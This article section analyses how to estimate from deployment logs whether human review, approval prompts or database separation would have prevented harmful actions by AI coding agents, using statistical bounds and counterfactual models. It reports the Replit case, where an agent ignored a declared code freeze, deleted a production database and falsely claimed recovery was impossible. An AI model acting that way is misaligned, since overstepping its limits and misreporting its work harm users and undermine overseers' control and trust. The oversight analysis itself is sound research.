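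Nobody seems to have published a test of bridge functions on logs of AI agents under human review, although one may exist under another name. The closest work, by Liu and colleagues, ranks agents from logs. It treats agent episodes as a POMDP with text observations and trains a model on the log to generate a compressed version of each next observation. The agent under evaluation then acts on these simulated observations step by step. The method evaluates a new agent rather than a new oversight rule and doesn't use bridge functions. An analyst could put a proposed gate into such a simulation, but would first have to correct for whatever the engineers in the log knew and didn't write down. Without two usable signals, the analyst can estimate only a range of possible effects from the log.

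## Bounding the effect of what the log does not record

An analyst who can't correct for a hidden confounder can still work out how far off the estimate could be. The result is a range whose width depends on what the analyst assumes about the missing information.

Suppose the company in the running example never logged whether a command targeted production or staging. It knows only that 1.0% of reviewed episodes failed (20 of 2,000) and 3.0% of unreviewed ones did (240 of 8,000). It wants to know how many of the 10,000 episodes would have failed if engineers had reviewed them all.

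### Assuming nothing about who gets reviewed

In 1990 the economist Charles Manski published bounds that use only the fact that an outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value. The 2,000 reviewed episodes would still have had 20 failures. Of the other 8,000, anywhere from none to all might have failed with review, so the failure rate lies between

20 / 10,000 = 0.2% and (20 + 8,000) / 10,000 = 80.2%.

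Collecting more episodes doesn't narrow this range, because its width is the share of episodes that nobody reviewed. By the same reasoning, the failure rate without any review is between 2.4% and 22.4%. Compared with no review, universal review could therefore lower the failure rate by as much as 22.2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 77.8. For a yes-or-no outcome, the range for this difference is always 100 points wide and includes zero. Namkoong and colleagues point out that such bounds are too wide to show that one action is better than another.

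Suppose the company also assumes that review never causes a failure. The 7,760 unreviewed episodes that ended well would then have ended well with review too, so at most 260 episodes, or 2.6%, would have failed. The range shrinks to 0.2%–2.6%. Its upper end equals the failure rate in the log, so review might still have prevented none of the logged failures. The range excludes harm from review only because the company assumed there was none. An engineer who wrongly refuses a repair would violate that assumption.

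### Limiting the influence of hidden factors

Narrowing the range requires a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced which cases were reviewed. The sensitivity parameter Γ sets this limit. Let e be the probability of review given everything in the log, and e(u) the probability given the log and the hidden factors u. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25.

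Statisticians use two versions of the limit. The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares the odds with and without knowledge of the hidden factors:

1/Γ ≤ odds(e(u)) / odds(e) ≤ Γ.

Paul Rosenbaum's model compares any two episodes that look the same in the log but differ in their hidden factors, u and u′:

odds(e(u)) / odds(e(u′)) ≤ Γ.

In both Rosenbaum's model and Tan's, Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (Baitairian, Sebastien and colleagues, 2025) describes Rosenbaum's model as better suited to matched pairs and Tan's to weighting. Neither model requires the analyst to identify or count the hidden factors.

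Tan's model leads directly to a range for the weights. Importance sampling gives each reviewed episode the weight 1/e, but the correct weight is 1/e(u), which equals 1 + 1/odds(e(u)). The odds can be off by a factor of at most Γ in either direction, and 1/odds(e) is the same as 1/e − 1. The correct weight therefore lies between

1 + (1/e − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/e − 1) × Γ.

Without the target column, e is 0.2 for every episode and 1/e − 1 is 4. Multiplying the 20 failures by the lowest and highest weights gives the range for universal review:

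| Γ | Weight of each failure | Failure rate if engineers reviewed everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3 to 9 | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.3 to 13 | 0.47% to 2.6% |
| 6 | 1.7 to 25 | 0.33% to 5.0% |

The upper end applies if all 20 failures happened in episodes that engineers were unusually unlikely to review, since each one would then represent many similar episodes that they did not review.

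At Γ = 3, the upper end reaches the observed failure rate of 2.6%, and the company can no longer claim that universal review would lower the rate. Namkoong and colleagues use the term design sensitivity for the value of Γ at which a bound crosses a threshold like this. Here it equals the ratio of the two raw failure rates, 3.0% and 1.0%, because under Tan's model the unreviewed episodes would have failed at most Γ times as often as the reviewed ones if engineers had reviewed them. These figures ignore sampling error. With only 20 failures among reviewed episodes, the company's claim is statistically secure only up to about Γ = 2.

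### How strong a real factor can be

Restoring the target column shows that engineers reviewed 60% of production steps. The odds of review were 1.5 for production steps, compared with 0.25 for all steps together. Leaving out the target therefore corresponds to Γ = 6 in Tan's model, twice the value at which the claim fails.

In Rosenbaum's model, the same omission corresponds to Γ = 13.5, because the odds of review are 1.5 for production and 0.11 for staging. Bruns-Smith (2021) notes in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* that Rosenbaum's parameter grows roughly like the square of Tan's. A claim that a result "holds up to Γ = 5" therefore means little unless it names the model.

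The range for Γ = 6, from 0.33% to 5.0%, contains the 0.75% that the company gets by adjusting for the target. But most of the range is above the raw rate of 1.0%, while the adjusted rate is below it. Γ limits only how strongly a hidden factor affects review, not whether the reviewed episodes were riskier or safer than the rest.

If engineers mostly picked the riskier steps for review, the unreviewed steps would have failed less often under review than the reviewed ones did, so an analyst who is confident of this can set the upper end at 1.0%. That bound would be correct for the target but wrong for a hidden factor such as a team's carefulness, which makes the reviewed episodes safer.

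Recording the target also makes the conclusion more robust to whatever is still missing. The analyst can apply the weight range separately to the 15 production failures and the 5 staging failures, which puts universal review between

(20 + 55/Γ) / 10,000 and (20 + 55 × Γ) / 10,000.

With Γ = 2, the range is 0.48% to 1.3%. The upper end now reaches 2.6% at Γ = 4.4 instead of Γ = 3. After allowing for sampling error, it reaches 2.6% at about Γ = 2.5 instead of Γ = 2.

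### Choosing Γ

Someone still has to decide which values of Γ are realistic. Baitairian and colleagues believe this difficulty is a major reason few analysts use these methods. They also find that most applied papers skip the methods for estimating Γ or use the simplest ones, which are flawed.

Analysts often choose Γ by comparing hidden factors with recorded ones. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests a value at which a hidden factor would affect the odds of treatment (here, review) about as much as the recorded variables do. The analyst removes one recorded variable at a time and calculates how far the odds move. Suppose the company's log also shows that engineers reviewed 66% of production steps during the day and 51% at night, and that the difference for staging was smaller. The odds of review at night are 1.04, compared with 1.5 when time of day is ignored, so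 Γ would be about 1.4.

If an unrecorded outage influenced review about as much as the shift did, universal review would lead to a failure rate between 0.6% and 1.0%, well below the 2.6% in the log. If it influenced review as much as the target did, the range would be 0.3% to 3.5%, and the company couldn't claim a benefit. The engineers who made the decisions are probably the best people to ask which case is closer. A colleague's spoken warning can easily outweigh anything in the log, so the missing factors may not be weaker than the recorded ones, even if teams log the factors they consider most important.

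Γ also has to cover the most extreme cases. If some engineers never switch the approval prompt on, their odds of review are zero and no finite Γ is large enough. The analyst then has to use Manski's worst-case bounds for their episodes. If those episodes make up 3% of the log, they alone add 3 percentage points to the width of the range.

Data can sometimes show that a proposed Γ is too small. Baitairian and colleagues provide what they believe is the first working method for doing this with negative controls, which are outcomes that the treatment can't have affected. For an agent, a negative control could be errors made before the high-stakes step. Suppose such errors occurred in 2% of reviewed production episodes and 3% of unreviewed ones. Sampling error aside, hidden factors must have caused the difference, because review came too late to do so, and Γ must be at least 3/2 = 1.5 to account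 for it.

A small randomized trial can serve the same purpose. If engineers reviewed a random sample of steps and 1.5% of those episodes failed, the range from the log would have to include 1.5%, which requires a Γ of at least 2.4. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* describes a similar check against bounds from another method. The company could get such bounds by comparing strict and lenient reviewers. All of these checks give only a minimum for Γ, because a hidden factor that has little effect on the control outcome may still have a large effect on damage.

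Published values come mostly from medicine. Rawat describes an application to hospital records of sepsis that used values between 1.4 and 2.5. There seem to be no comparable values for engineers who review AI agents, and there is no obvious reason to expect their decisions to depend on unrecorded facts to the same degree as doctors' do.

### Sharp bounds

A bound is sharp if no narrower one is valid under the same assumptions. The table above gives sharp bounds because failures are rare. With common outcomes, the same calculation can give absurd results. Suppose half of the reviewed episodes end with an unfinished task, e is 0.2 and Γ is 3. Giving every unfinished episode the maximum weight of 13 leads to a rate of

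0.2 × 0.5 × 13 = 130%.

The mistake is that the weights of all reviewed episodes have to add up to the size of the log. If some episodes count for more, others must count for less. The worst combination that respects this gives the maximum weight to a share 1/(1 + Γ) of the reviewed episodes, here a quarter, and the minimum weight of 2.33 to the rest. The quarter with the maximum weight all have unfinished tasks, as do another quarter with the minimum weight, so the highest possible rate is

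0.2 × (0.25 × 13 + 0.25 × 2.33) ≈ 77%.

According to *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2026), existing methods often replace the exact set of possibilities with a coarse approximation, which makes the bounds wider than necessary. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for the bound when there is a single decision with any number of options, which would suit an overseer who can allow an action, refuse it, or ask the agent a question. It also derives an estimator of the bound, and this estimator has the lowest possible variance in large samples.

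They aim to find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one. In simulated data, they chose policies by worst-case value and measured the improvement over random decisions. With weak confounding (Γ = 2), this gave a smaller improvement than ordinary weighting, 1.12 compared with 1.31. With stronger confounding (Γ = 6), the improvement was 0.09 with ordinary weighting, 0.40 with an earlier robust method and 0.89 with the sharp bound.

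Hess and colleagues also used data from a large randomized trial of stroke treatments. They created hidden confounding by deleting 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removing blood pressure from the data. Their method found its best policy at Γ = 24. If the four treatment groups were about equally large, these deletions correspond to a Γ of only about 2 to 3, so the value that produces the best policy is not a good estimate of the amount of confounding.

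### When hidden factors affect every step

The analysis so far assumes one review decision per episode. With more decisions, even a weak hidden factor can have a very large effect on the estimate. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an artificial example in which the decisions don't affect the outcome.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and always succeed, the other half are hard and always fail, and the log doesn't record difficulty. Engineers review each step of an easy task with probability 54.5% and each step of a hard task with probability 45.5%, a ratio of 1.2. Among ten-step episodes in which every step was reviewed, easy tasks outnumber hard ones by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1. Among fifty-step episodes reviewed at every step, they do so by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100 to 1.

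The failure rate estimated from the log would then be 14% when all ten steps are reviewed and 86% when none are, although the true rate is 50% either way. Reweighting can't fix this because all fully reviewed episodes have the same recorded history and get the same weight. In Rosenbaum's model, the hidden factor corresponds to a Γ of only 1.44 at each step. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that estimates are almost always unreliable if hidden factors can influence every decision.

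In one-decision confounding, hidden factors influence only one decision, at a known step. In a hospital, that decision might be whether to give antibiotics on arrival, if the staff then follow protocols based on recorded measurements.

Many agent deployments may come close to having only one confounded decision. A developer decides at the start of a session whether to turn on approval prompts, possibly for reasons that aren't in the log, and the recorded setting determines everything after that. A reviewer's individual refusals count as part of review, so they don't add confounded decisions as long as the proposed rule keeps the same kind of reviewers. But the assumption fails if developers switch prompts on and off during a session in response to things the log omits.

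To find the worst case, Namkoong and colleagues keep the observed outcomes where the logged decision matches the proposed one. They apply Γ only to the cases where the decision went the other way. For a yes-or-no outcome and a single decision, this has a simple form: if engineers had reviewed the unreviewed episodes, the odds of failure would be at most Γ times the odds among reviewed episodes. For other outcomes, they fit a regression to the weighted outcome in which errors on one side count Γ times as much as errors on the other. With z for the error, the loss is

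½ × (Γ × z²) if z is negative, and ½ × z² otherwise.

This reduces the fitted value and gives a lower bound on the average outcome. Multiplying or dividing every importance weight by Γ gives a cruder bound.

The first test used a simulator of sepsis patients with up to five treatment steps. The researchers compared policies that started with antibiotics to policies that didn't. The true Γ for the first decision was 5, and their bounds showed that starting with antibiotics was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. The crude bound showed this only up to 1.75, so it could not have supported the conclusion at the true Γ.

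The second test simulated speech therapy for children with autism who speak very little. One plan began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The other used the device throughout. When the first plan was better and the true Γ was 2, its advantage held under the bounds up to Γ = 4.2. When the first plan was worse, ordinary off-policy evaluation rated it as better, but the bounds at Γ = 2 correctly showed that hidden factors could explain the apparent advantage. With no confounding in the simulated data, the advantage held up to Γ = 2.78 with the new bounds and 1.32 with the crude ones.

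Both simulators confounded exactly one decision, as the method assumes. Namkoong and colleagues also kept the episodes short, because a lack of overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps. They leave open the case of two to five confounded decisions because it leads to a much harder optimization problem. An agent that runs for forty steps, with reviewers deciding at each step which commands to look at, is well outside the range of these tests.

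### Lasting and changing hidden factors

The bias in the artificial example grows so quickly because the same hidden factor influences every step. If the factor changes at random from step to step, the errors can't build up this way. Suppose each of ten steps can cause damage by itself, engineers review 20% of steps, and 0.1% of reviewed steps cause damage. With Γ = 2, reviewing every step would lead to damage in at most 0.18% of steps. If nothing carries over between steps, the bound for the whole episode is about 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for an estimate that assumes no confounding. The ratio stays at 1.8 however many steps there are.

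In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) apply this idea to processes that run indefinitely. They derive sharp bounds on the long-run average outcome under Tan's model, provided that past actions don't influence the hidden factors. Without this condition, they warn, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". Their method could apply to an agent that monitors servers around the clock and has no separate episodes. The exact calculation is practical only when there are few possible states, so they also develop an approximate one.

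Kallus and Zhou treat a hidden factor that stays fixed throughout as compatible with their condition. Bruns-Smith in effect disagrees, because a fixed hidden factor makes the next observation depend on the whole history, not just the current state. This seems right, since earlier events give clues about the hidden factor. Bruns-Smith's bounds for a limited number of steps require hidden factors to be drawn afresh at each step.

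Bruns-Smith compared these bounds, which assume there are no lasting hidden factors, with those of Namkoong and colleagues, which don't. In one 20-step benchmark, the logged policy had a value of −18.2 and the proposed policy about −15.7. With confounding in only the first step, Bruns-Smith's lower bound for the proposed policy was −16.0, enough to show an improvement, while the bound from Namkoong and colleagues was −64.5. The difference shows how much an analyst gains by assuming there are no lasting hidden factors. It doesn't show that the method of Namkoong and colleagues is worse, because that method also protects against such factors.

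That assumption will rarely be justified for agents. Many episodes last only minutes or hours, so an outage, a missing backup or an inexperienced team usually affects the whole episode. A reviewer's momentary distraction comes closer to satisfying the assumption.

Bruns-Smith adds a second parameter, Δ, which limits how far a hidden factor can change the odds of what happens next. This can help a lot, because a factor that strongly influences review but barely influences outcomes causes little bias. In a simulated navigation task, the proposed policy's advantage was certain only for values of Γ below 3. With Δ = 2, it was certain for every value of Γ tested, up to 10. For agents, a low Δ would be reasonable for a reviewer's mood but not for the existence of a backup, which can determine how much harm a deletion does.

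*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) avoids sensitivity parameters by deriving bounds from assumptions about when confounding occurs, without limiting its strength. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) keeps a sensitivity parameter but considers a factor that stays fixed throughout, and it addresses what could have happened in one recorded episode rather than on average.

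### Anthropic's flagged sessions

The methods above require access to the log. Outsiders often have only two percentages, such as those in Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode. Between May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The rate of unrequested harm at this level or above was 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode.

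Epidemiologists use a measure called the E-value for comparisons like this. Suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in manual sessions as in auto mode sessions, and multiplies the risk of serious harm by b. If the mode itself has no effect, this factor can produce a ratio between the two harm rates of at most

a × b / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the number one gets by setting a and b equal and solving for the observed ratio RR:

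E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

Here RR is 6.3/2.4 = 2.625, so E is about 4.7. To explain the whole gap, a factor would have to be at least 4.7 times as common in manual sessions and raise the risk at least 4.7-fold, though if one of these numbers is larger, the other can be smaller. For example, a factor ten times as common could explain the gap by raising the risk 3.2-fold.

Target type in the running example is almost that strong. Reviewed steps target production six times as often as unreviewed steps (60% compared with 10%), and unreviewed production steps fail 4.5 times as often as unreviewed staging steps. If review had no effect, the difference in targets alone would make reviewed steps fail 2.3 times as often as unreviewed ones.

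In Anthropic's data, production work could matter even more. A session that never touches a production system will rarely cause production-level harm, so b could be very large. Production work would then need to be only about 2.6 times as common in manual sessions to explain the gap. This is plausible, because Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes production changes personally. But the gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, which is harder to explain by production access alone. The announcement doesn't include the number of sessions in each group, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

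The E-value also doesn't account for how these sessions were selected. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with users assigned at random, and 63 sessions in each mode caused serious harm. The pipeline flags all of these. In manual mode it also flags 937 sessions without serious harm, so 6.3% of flagged sessions (63 of 1,000) caused serious harm. In auto mode, blocked attempts trigger extra flags, so the pipeline flags 2,562 sessions without serious harm, and the share is 2.4% (63 of 2,625).

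These made-up numbers reproduce Anthropic's percentages even though the two modes are equally safe and there is no hidden confounder. An E-value of 4.7 doesn't rule this out, because it only measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the gap. Finding the gap at every severity level doesn't rule it out either, because extra flagged sessions without harm lower auto mode's percentage at every level.

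The comparison could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, if the pipeline flags more harmless sessions in manual mode. To settle this, Anthropic could divide the number of harmful sessions in each mode by the total number of sessions in that mode, including unflagged ones. The result would still depend on the pipeline detecting serious harm equally often in both modes, which Anthropic could check by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions.

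## Judging a single incident

An investigator may have to decide whether human review would have stopped an AI agent from deleting a particular database. Even if the company knew its exact failure rates with and without review, and no hidden factor distorted them, those rates might not be enough to answer that question.

Suppose episodes fail half the time with review and half the time without it. Two very different cases fit these rates. In the first, a coin toss decides each episode regardless of review. Heads means failure and tails means success, so review never prevents a failure. In the second, heads means failure without review and success with it, and tails means the reverse. Review would then have prevented every failure among the unreviewed episodes and turned every success among them into a failure. A randomized experiment finds a 50% failure rate in both groups in either case.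 Running more episodes doesn't help tell the cases apart, because each episode shows only the outcome with review or the outcome without it.

### Bounds from failure rates

The probability of necessity, the chance that a failure without oversight would not have occurred with it, is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, work out how much failure rates can reveal about it. Let p₀ be the failure rate without review and p₁ the rate with it. If review was as good as random, then

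(p₀ − p₁) / p₀ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₁) / p₀,

where a lower bound below 0 counts as 0 and an upper bound above 1 counts as 1. The lower bound holds because at most a share p₁ of all episodes would have failed with review, so review must have saved the rest of the p₀ failures. The upper bound holds because every saved episode has to be among the 1 − p₁ that succeed with review. For the coin, the bounds are 0 and 1.

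If review never causes a failure, the probability of necessity equals the lower bound. Without that assumption it can be higher, because if review causes some failures and the overall rates stay the same, it must also prevent more of them. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives a medical example in which half of all patients survive without treatment. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the others. A second cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both lead to 80% survival, so counting deaths in a trial can't distinguish them. Of the patients who would die untreated, the first treatment would save 60% and the second 80%.

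In the running example, 3.0% of unreviewed episodes failed and 1.0% of reviewed ones did, so the lower bound is 1 − 1.0/3.0, or 0.67. The upper bound is 1. The table gives the lower bound separately for each target. Its last column shows the lower bound that remains if hidden factors could have shifted the odds of review by a factor of two (Γ = 2).

| Type of failure | Lower bound | 95% interval for the bound | Lower bound at Γ = 2 |
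|---|---|---|---|
| Any, from raw rates | 0.67 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Any, adjusted for target | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Production | 0.875 | 0.78 to 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Staging | 0.72 | 0.32 to 0.88 | 0.44 |

The 0.77 is an average over all 240 unreviewed failures. Someone judging a production incident should use 0.875, the production figure, since the log shows what the command targeted. Accounting for more details, such as the time of day or the kind of command, would change the figure again and leave fewer episodes to calculate it from. The staging bound already depends on only five reviewed failures.

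All of these bounds are too high if the reviewed steps were safer to begin with. At a Γ of about 7, the lower bound for production would fall to 11%, the prevention rate implied by the testers' catch rate.

### Combining an experiment with the log

Tian and Pearl also derive a lower bound that holds however strong the hidden confounding is. It needs the failure rate that universal review would produce, ideally from a randomized trial, along with the ordinary log:

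probability of necessity ≥ [P(Y = 1) − P(Y(1) = 1)] / P(R = 0, Y = 1).

The log has an overall failure rate of 2.6%, and unreviewed failures make up 2.4% of all episodes. If a trial confirmed the adjusted estimate of a 0.75% failure rate under universal review, the bound would be (2.6 − 0.75)/2.4 = 0.77, as before. If the trial found a rate of 1.5%, the bound would be only 0.46.

Combining trial data with data from outside the trial can change the answer substantially. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a drug that a patient chose to take before dying. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who weren't. From the trial alone, one might put the chance that the drug was to blame at (16 − 14)/16, or 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial's death rate without the drug implies that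 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken it. The people who avoided the drug account for all 28 of those deaths, so both users who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, leaving sampling error aside. Tian and Pearl chose the numbers to make this point, and real data will rarely be so clear.

### "More likely than not"

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) explains that in medical malpractice, a patient has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury. Applying this "but for" test to an agent would first require deciding which oversight rule the operator should have had.

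The usual standard of proof is "more probable than not", or a probability above 0.5. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk, citing the epidemiology guide in the 1994 *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* from the US Federal Judicial Center. This requirement follows from the formula, since the lower bound is above 0.5 when p₀ is more than twice p₁. The doubling rule is conservative because, without confounding, a ratio above 2 is enough to meet the standard, but a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the claim is false, as the true probability can lie anywhere between the bounds.

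In the running example, the ratio is 3 in the raw data, 8 for production and 3.6 for staging. If review was assigned as if at random, the lower bound is above 0.5 in all three cases. It stays above 0.5 for any Γ below 4 in production, below about 1.8 in staging, and below 1.5 in the raw data. Sampling error alone could bring the staging and raw-data bounds below 0.5.

### When the failure was certain without review

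If failure was certain without review (p₀ = 1), both bounds equal 1 − p₁. If p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.2, they are still close, at 0.78 and 0.89.

An investigator can often get close to this situation by starting just before the harmful command. Across all production steps, only 10% ended in damage without review, but once an agent is about to delete a database that has no backup, damage is almost certain if the command runs. The link between the outcomes with and without review then hardly matters, and the investigator needs only the chance of damage with review from that point on. That chance depends on whether the reviewer would have refused the command and on what the agent would have done next. Blind re-review can help estimate the first, and repeated reruns can help estimate the second.

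This doesn't work when the harm depended on chance after the command ran. If an agent weakens a password and an attacker happens to find the account a week later, failure was far from certain when the command ran, so the bounds may be wide.

### Models that choose one answer

Some methods produce a single answer by assuming how chance works. A structural causal model treats each outcome as a fixed function of the decision and a noise term, which represents everything else that influenced the outcome. To answer a counterfactual question, an analyst infers the noise from what happened, changes the decision and recalculates the outcome. The two coin worlds are two such models, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is right.

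Oberst and Sontag demonstrate the same problem with four possible outcomes. Outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities of 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the logged action, and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under an alternative action. One can simulate either action by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of these lengths and drawing a random point. If outcome 2 occurred and the pieces are in numerical order, the same point gives outcome 3 under the alternative action. Swapping the last two pieces for both actions gives outcome 4 instead. Experiments can't show which order is right, because the order doesn't change any outcome's probability under either action.

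The first answer is strange, because the alternative action made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability: the outcome can change only to one whose probability rose relative to that of the observed outcome. The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a random number gⱼ for each outcome j from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome is the j with the largest value of

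log pⱼ + gⱼ.

To compute the counterfactual, the model keeps the numbers gⱼ and replaces the probabilities pⱼ. With only two outcomes, such as failure and success, stability implies that if review lowers the failure rate, it never causes a failure. The model then always gives Tian and Pearl's lower bound, which is 0 for the coin and 0.67 for the raw rates in the running example. An investigator who reports this number as a finding has ruled out the higher values in the range by assumption.

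A model that lacks an important variable can also produce a convincing story about an individual case. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated sepsis patients, hiding blood sugar and diabetes from the model. The model predicted that a new treatment policy would do better than the simulated doctors, but it did worse. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. Comparing one of these cases with the full record revealed the mistake, because the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag recommend the method for finding cases that experts should examine, which seems a better use than deciding who was at fault.

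*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead calculates bounds over all causal models that fit the data, while still assuming stability and a related condition. Its method looks for the fewest action changes that would have led to a good enough result on average, whichever of these models is true. In Frozen Lake, a simple navigation game, policies chosen this way had an average worst-case value of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model alone. The Gumbel-max model also often underestimated how many actions had to change. In an incident report, the same error could mean claiming that one refusal would have been enough when two were needed.

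Bounds without such assumptions are often useless. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that they can run from 0 to 1, and that wide bounds at individual steps quickly compound over an episode.

The choice of causal model matters less for other purposes, such as training agents. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals for training and can use any causal model that fits the environment, because its training signal is correct on average under every such model. Being correct on average doesn't help a court that has to decide a single case.

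### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A language model's random choices come from a computer program, so one can store and reuse them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this with Gumbel-max sampling. The software saves the state of the random number generator for each token (a word or part of a word), changes something in the text, and generates the rest with the same random numbers. In one test, the researchers changed the name of a sea captain in a story from Lyra to Maeve. The new story began with the same sentences but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love instead of sailing off alone.

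Restarting the model with the same random seed is not enough. Chatzi and colleagues point out that if the input has a different number of tokens, the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens they originally produced. Adding a refusal message to an agent's context would cause this mismatch.

Even correctly matched noise can mislead when the situation has changed. Suppose an agent in a text game picks option 2, hiding from a bear, but in another scene option 2 means facing a lion. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, use this example to show that token-level methods favor the same token even when it now stands for the opposite behavior. They suggest sorting actions by meaning, for instance into cautious and bold, and carrying over the category instead of the token. For a coding agent, the categories might be "looks for a safer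 route" and "tries to get around the block". The answer may depend on which categories the analyst chooses.

The seed also doesn't affect anything outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study an agent that configures a mobile network, and they handle the model's noise separately from the network's. They know the model's noise because their software generated it. The network's noise, such as changes in signal strength and traffic, is hidden, so they use a simulator to infer it from the logged result. When they predicted what would have happened under a different instruction, this method had 46% less error for data throughput and 33% less for delay than simply running the system again with that instruction. But they could measure these errors only because their "real" network was a simulation, which they could rerun with the same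 seed.

A human reviewer's decision cannot be reproduced exactly, even if the model and the environment can be. Whether an engineer would have refused a command at 4 p.m. on a particular day may have depended on the previous forty approval prompts or on a phone call. Blind re-review can estimate how often similar engineers refuse, which gives only a probability that this engineer would have refused.

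### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours "vibe coding", or building software by telling an AI what to do in plain language. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent falsely wrote that recovery was impossible. Lemkin reported, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that rolling back the database did work.

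Lemkin recovered the data despite what the agent had written, so in a sense human oversight did help. If "failure" means permanent loss of the data, there was no failure to prevent. Below, "failure" means the deletion itself and the disruption that followed, and the question is whether review would have prevented them.

The only oversight in place was written instructions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters. Screenshots described by SFist (2025) also show a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent had direct access to the live data and could ignore both. SaaStr adds that enforcing a freeze on the platform was impossible. The first factor of the prevention rate, the chance that the harmful action reaches an overseer in time, was therefore zero under the rule in force. With an enforced approval prompt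 before every database change, it would have been close to 1, because no change would have run until Lemkin responded, however long he took.

The second factor, the chance of a refusal, is much harder to judge. During a freeze, a reviewer should refuse any proposed change, even without understanding the command. Lemkin, who had written eleven warnings, seems likely to have done so. But SaaStr says it never realized that development and live data shared one database, so a prompt to clear some tables might have looked like routine work on test data. After 100 hours of prompts, Lemkin might also have approved it by reflex, as most of Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. SaaStr's account doesn't include the command, so an outsider can't show it to new reviewers. Lemkin's own opinion today would be subject to hindsight bias.

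The third factor, the chance that no harm follows a refusal, may be lower here because the agent kept changing code despite the warnings and might have tried another destructive command after a refusal. But unlike a warning in a chat, a gate stops a command from running. If the gate covered every route to the database, each new attempt would have led to another prompt.

Suppose the first factor is 1 and the third is 0.8, as in the running example. If Lemkin had a 90% chance of refusing, the prevention rate is 0.72. If he had a 5% chance, the rate that the testers reached after many prompts, the prevention rate is 0.04. Review would more likely than not have prevented the deletion only if his chance of refusing was above 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. The public record doesn't settle whether it was, though the freeze makes that seem more plausible. The outcome of an actual dispute would probably depend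 on what the prompt would have shown.

Replit addressed the problem by separating databases rather than relying on better review. In a post quoted by NDTV, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said that the company had begun separating development and production databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's documentation page *Development and production*, agent sessions now connect to the development database. For most apps, the agent can also read production data, but only through a read-only copy.

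It is much easier to judge whether separating the test and production databases would have prevented the incident. The same command would have deleted test data instead, even if Lemkin was tired or had misunderstood the situation. The answer depends only on whether the separation works and whether the agent has another way to reach production, and engineers can test both.

Changes still need review after the separation. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported in 2025 that developers had to move changes into production by hand. A person could still approve a harmful change at that point, but they would have fewer decisions to make and would know that each one affected live data.

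## Recording deployments so that the question can be answered

An operator who wants a clearer answer than the Replit record allows has to decide before the next failure what to log, which states to save and which actions to review at random.

### What to log

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Everything the model received, including the user's request and tool results | Reruns from a logged step |
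| Every proposed action with its arguments, whether or not it ran | Replay, and tracing what the agent tried after a refusal |
| Monitor score, threshold and monitor version | Replay at other thresholds |
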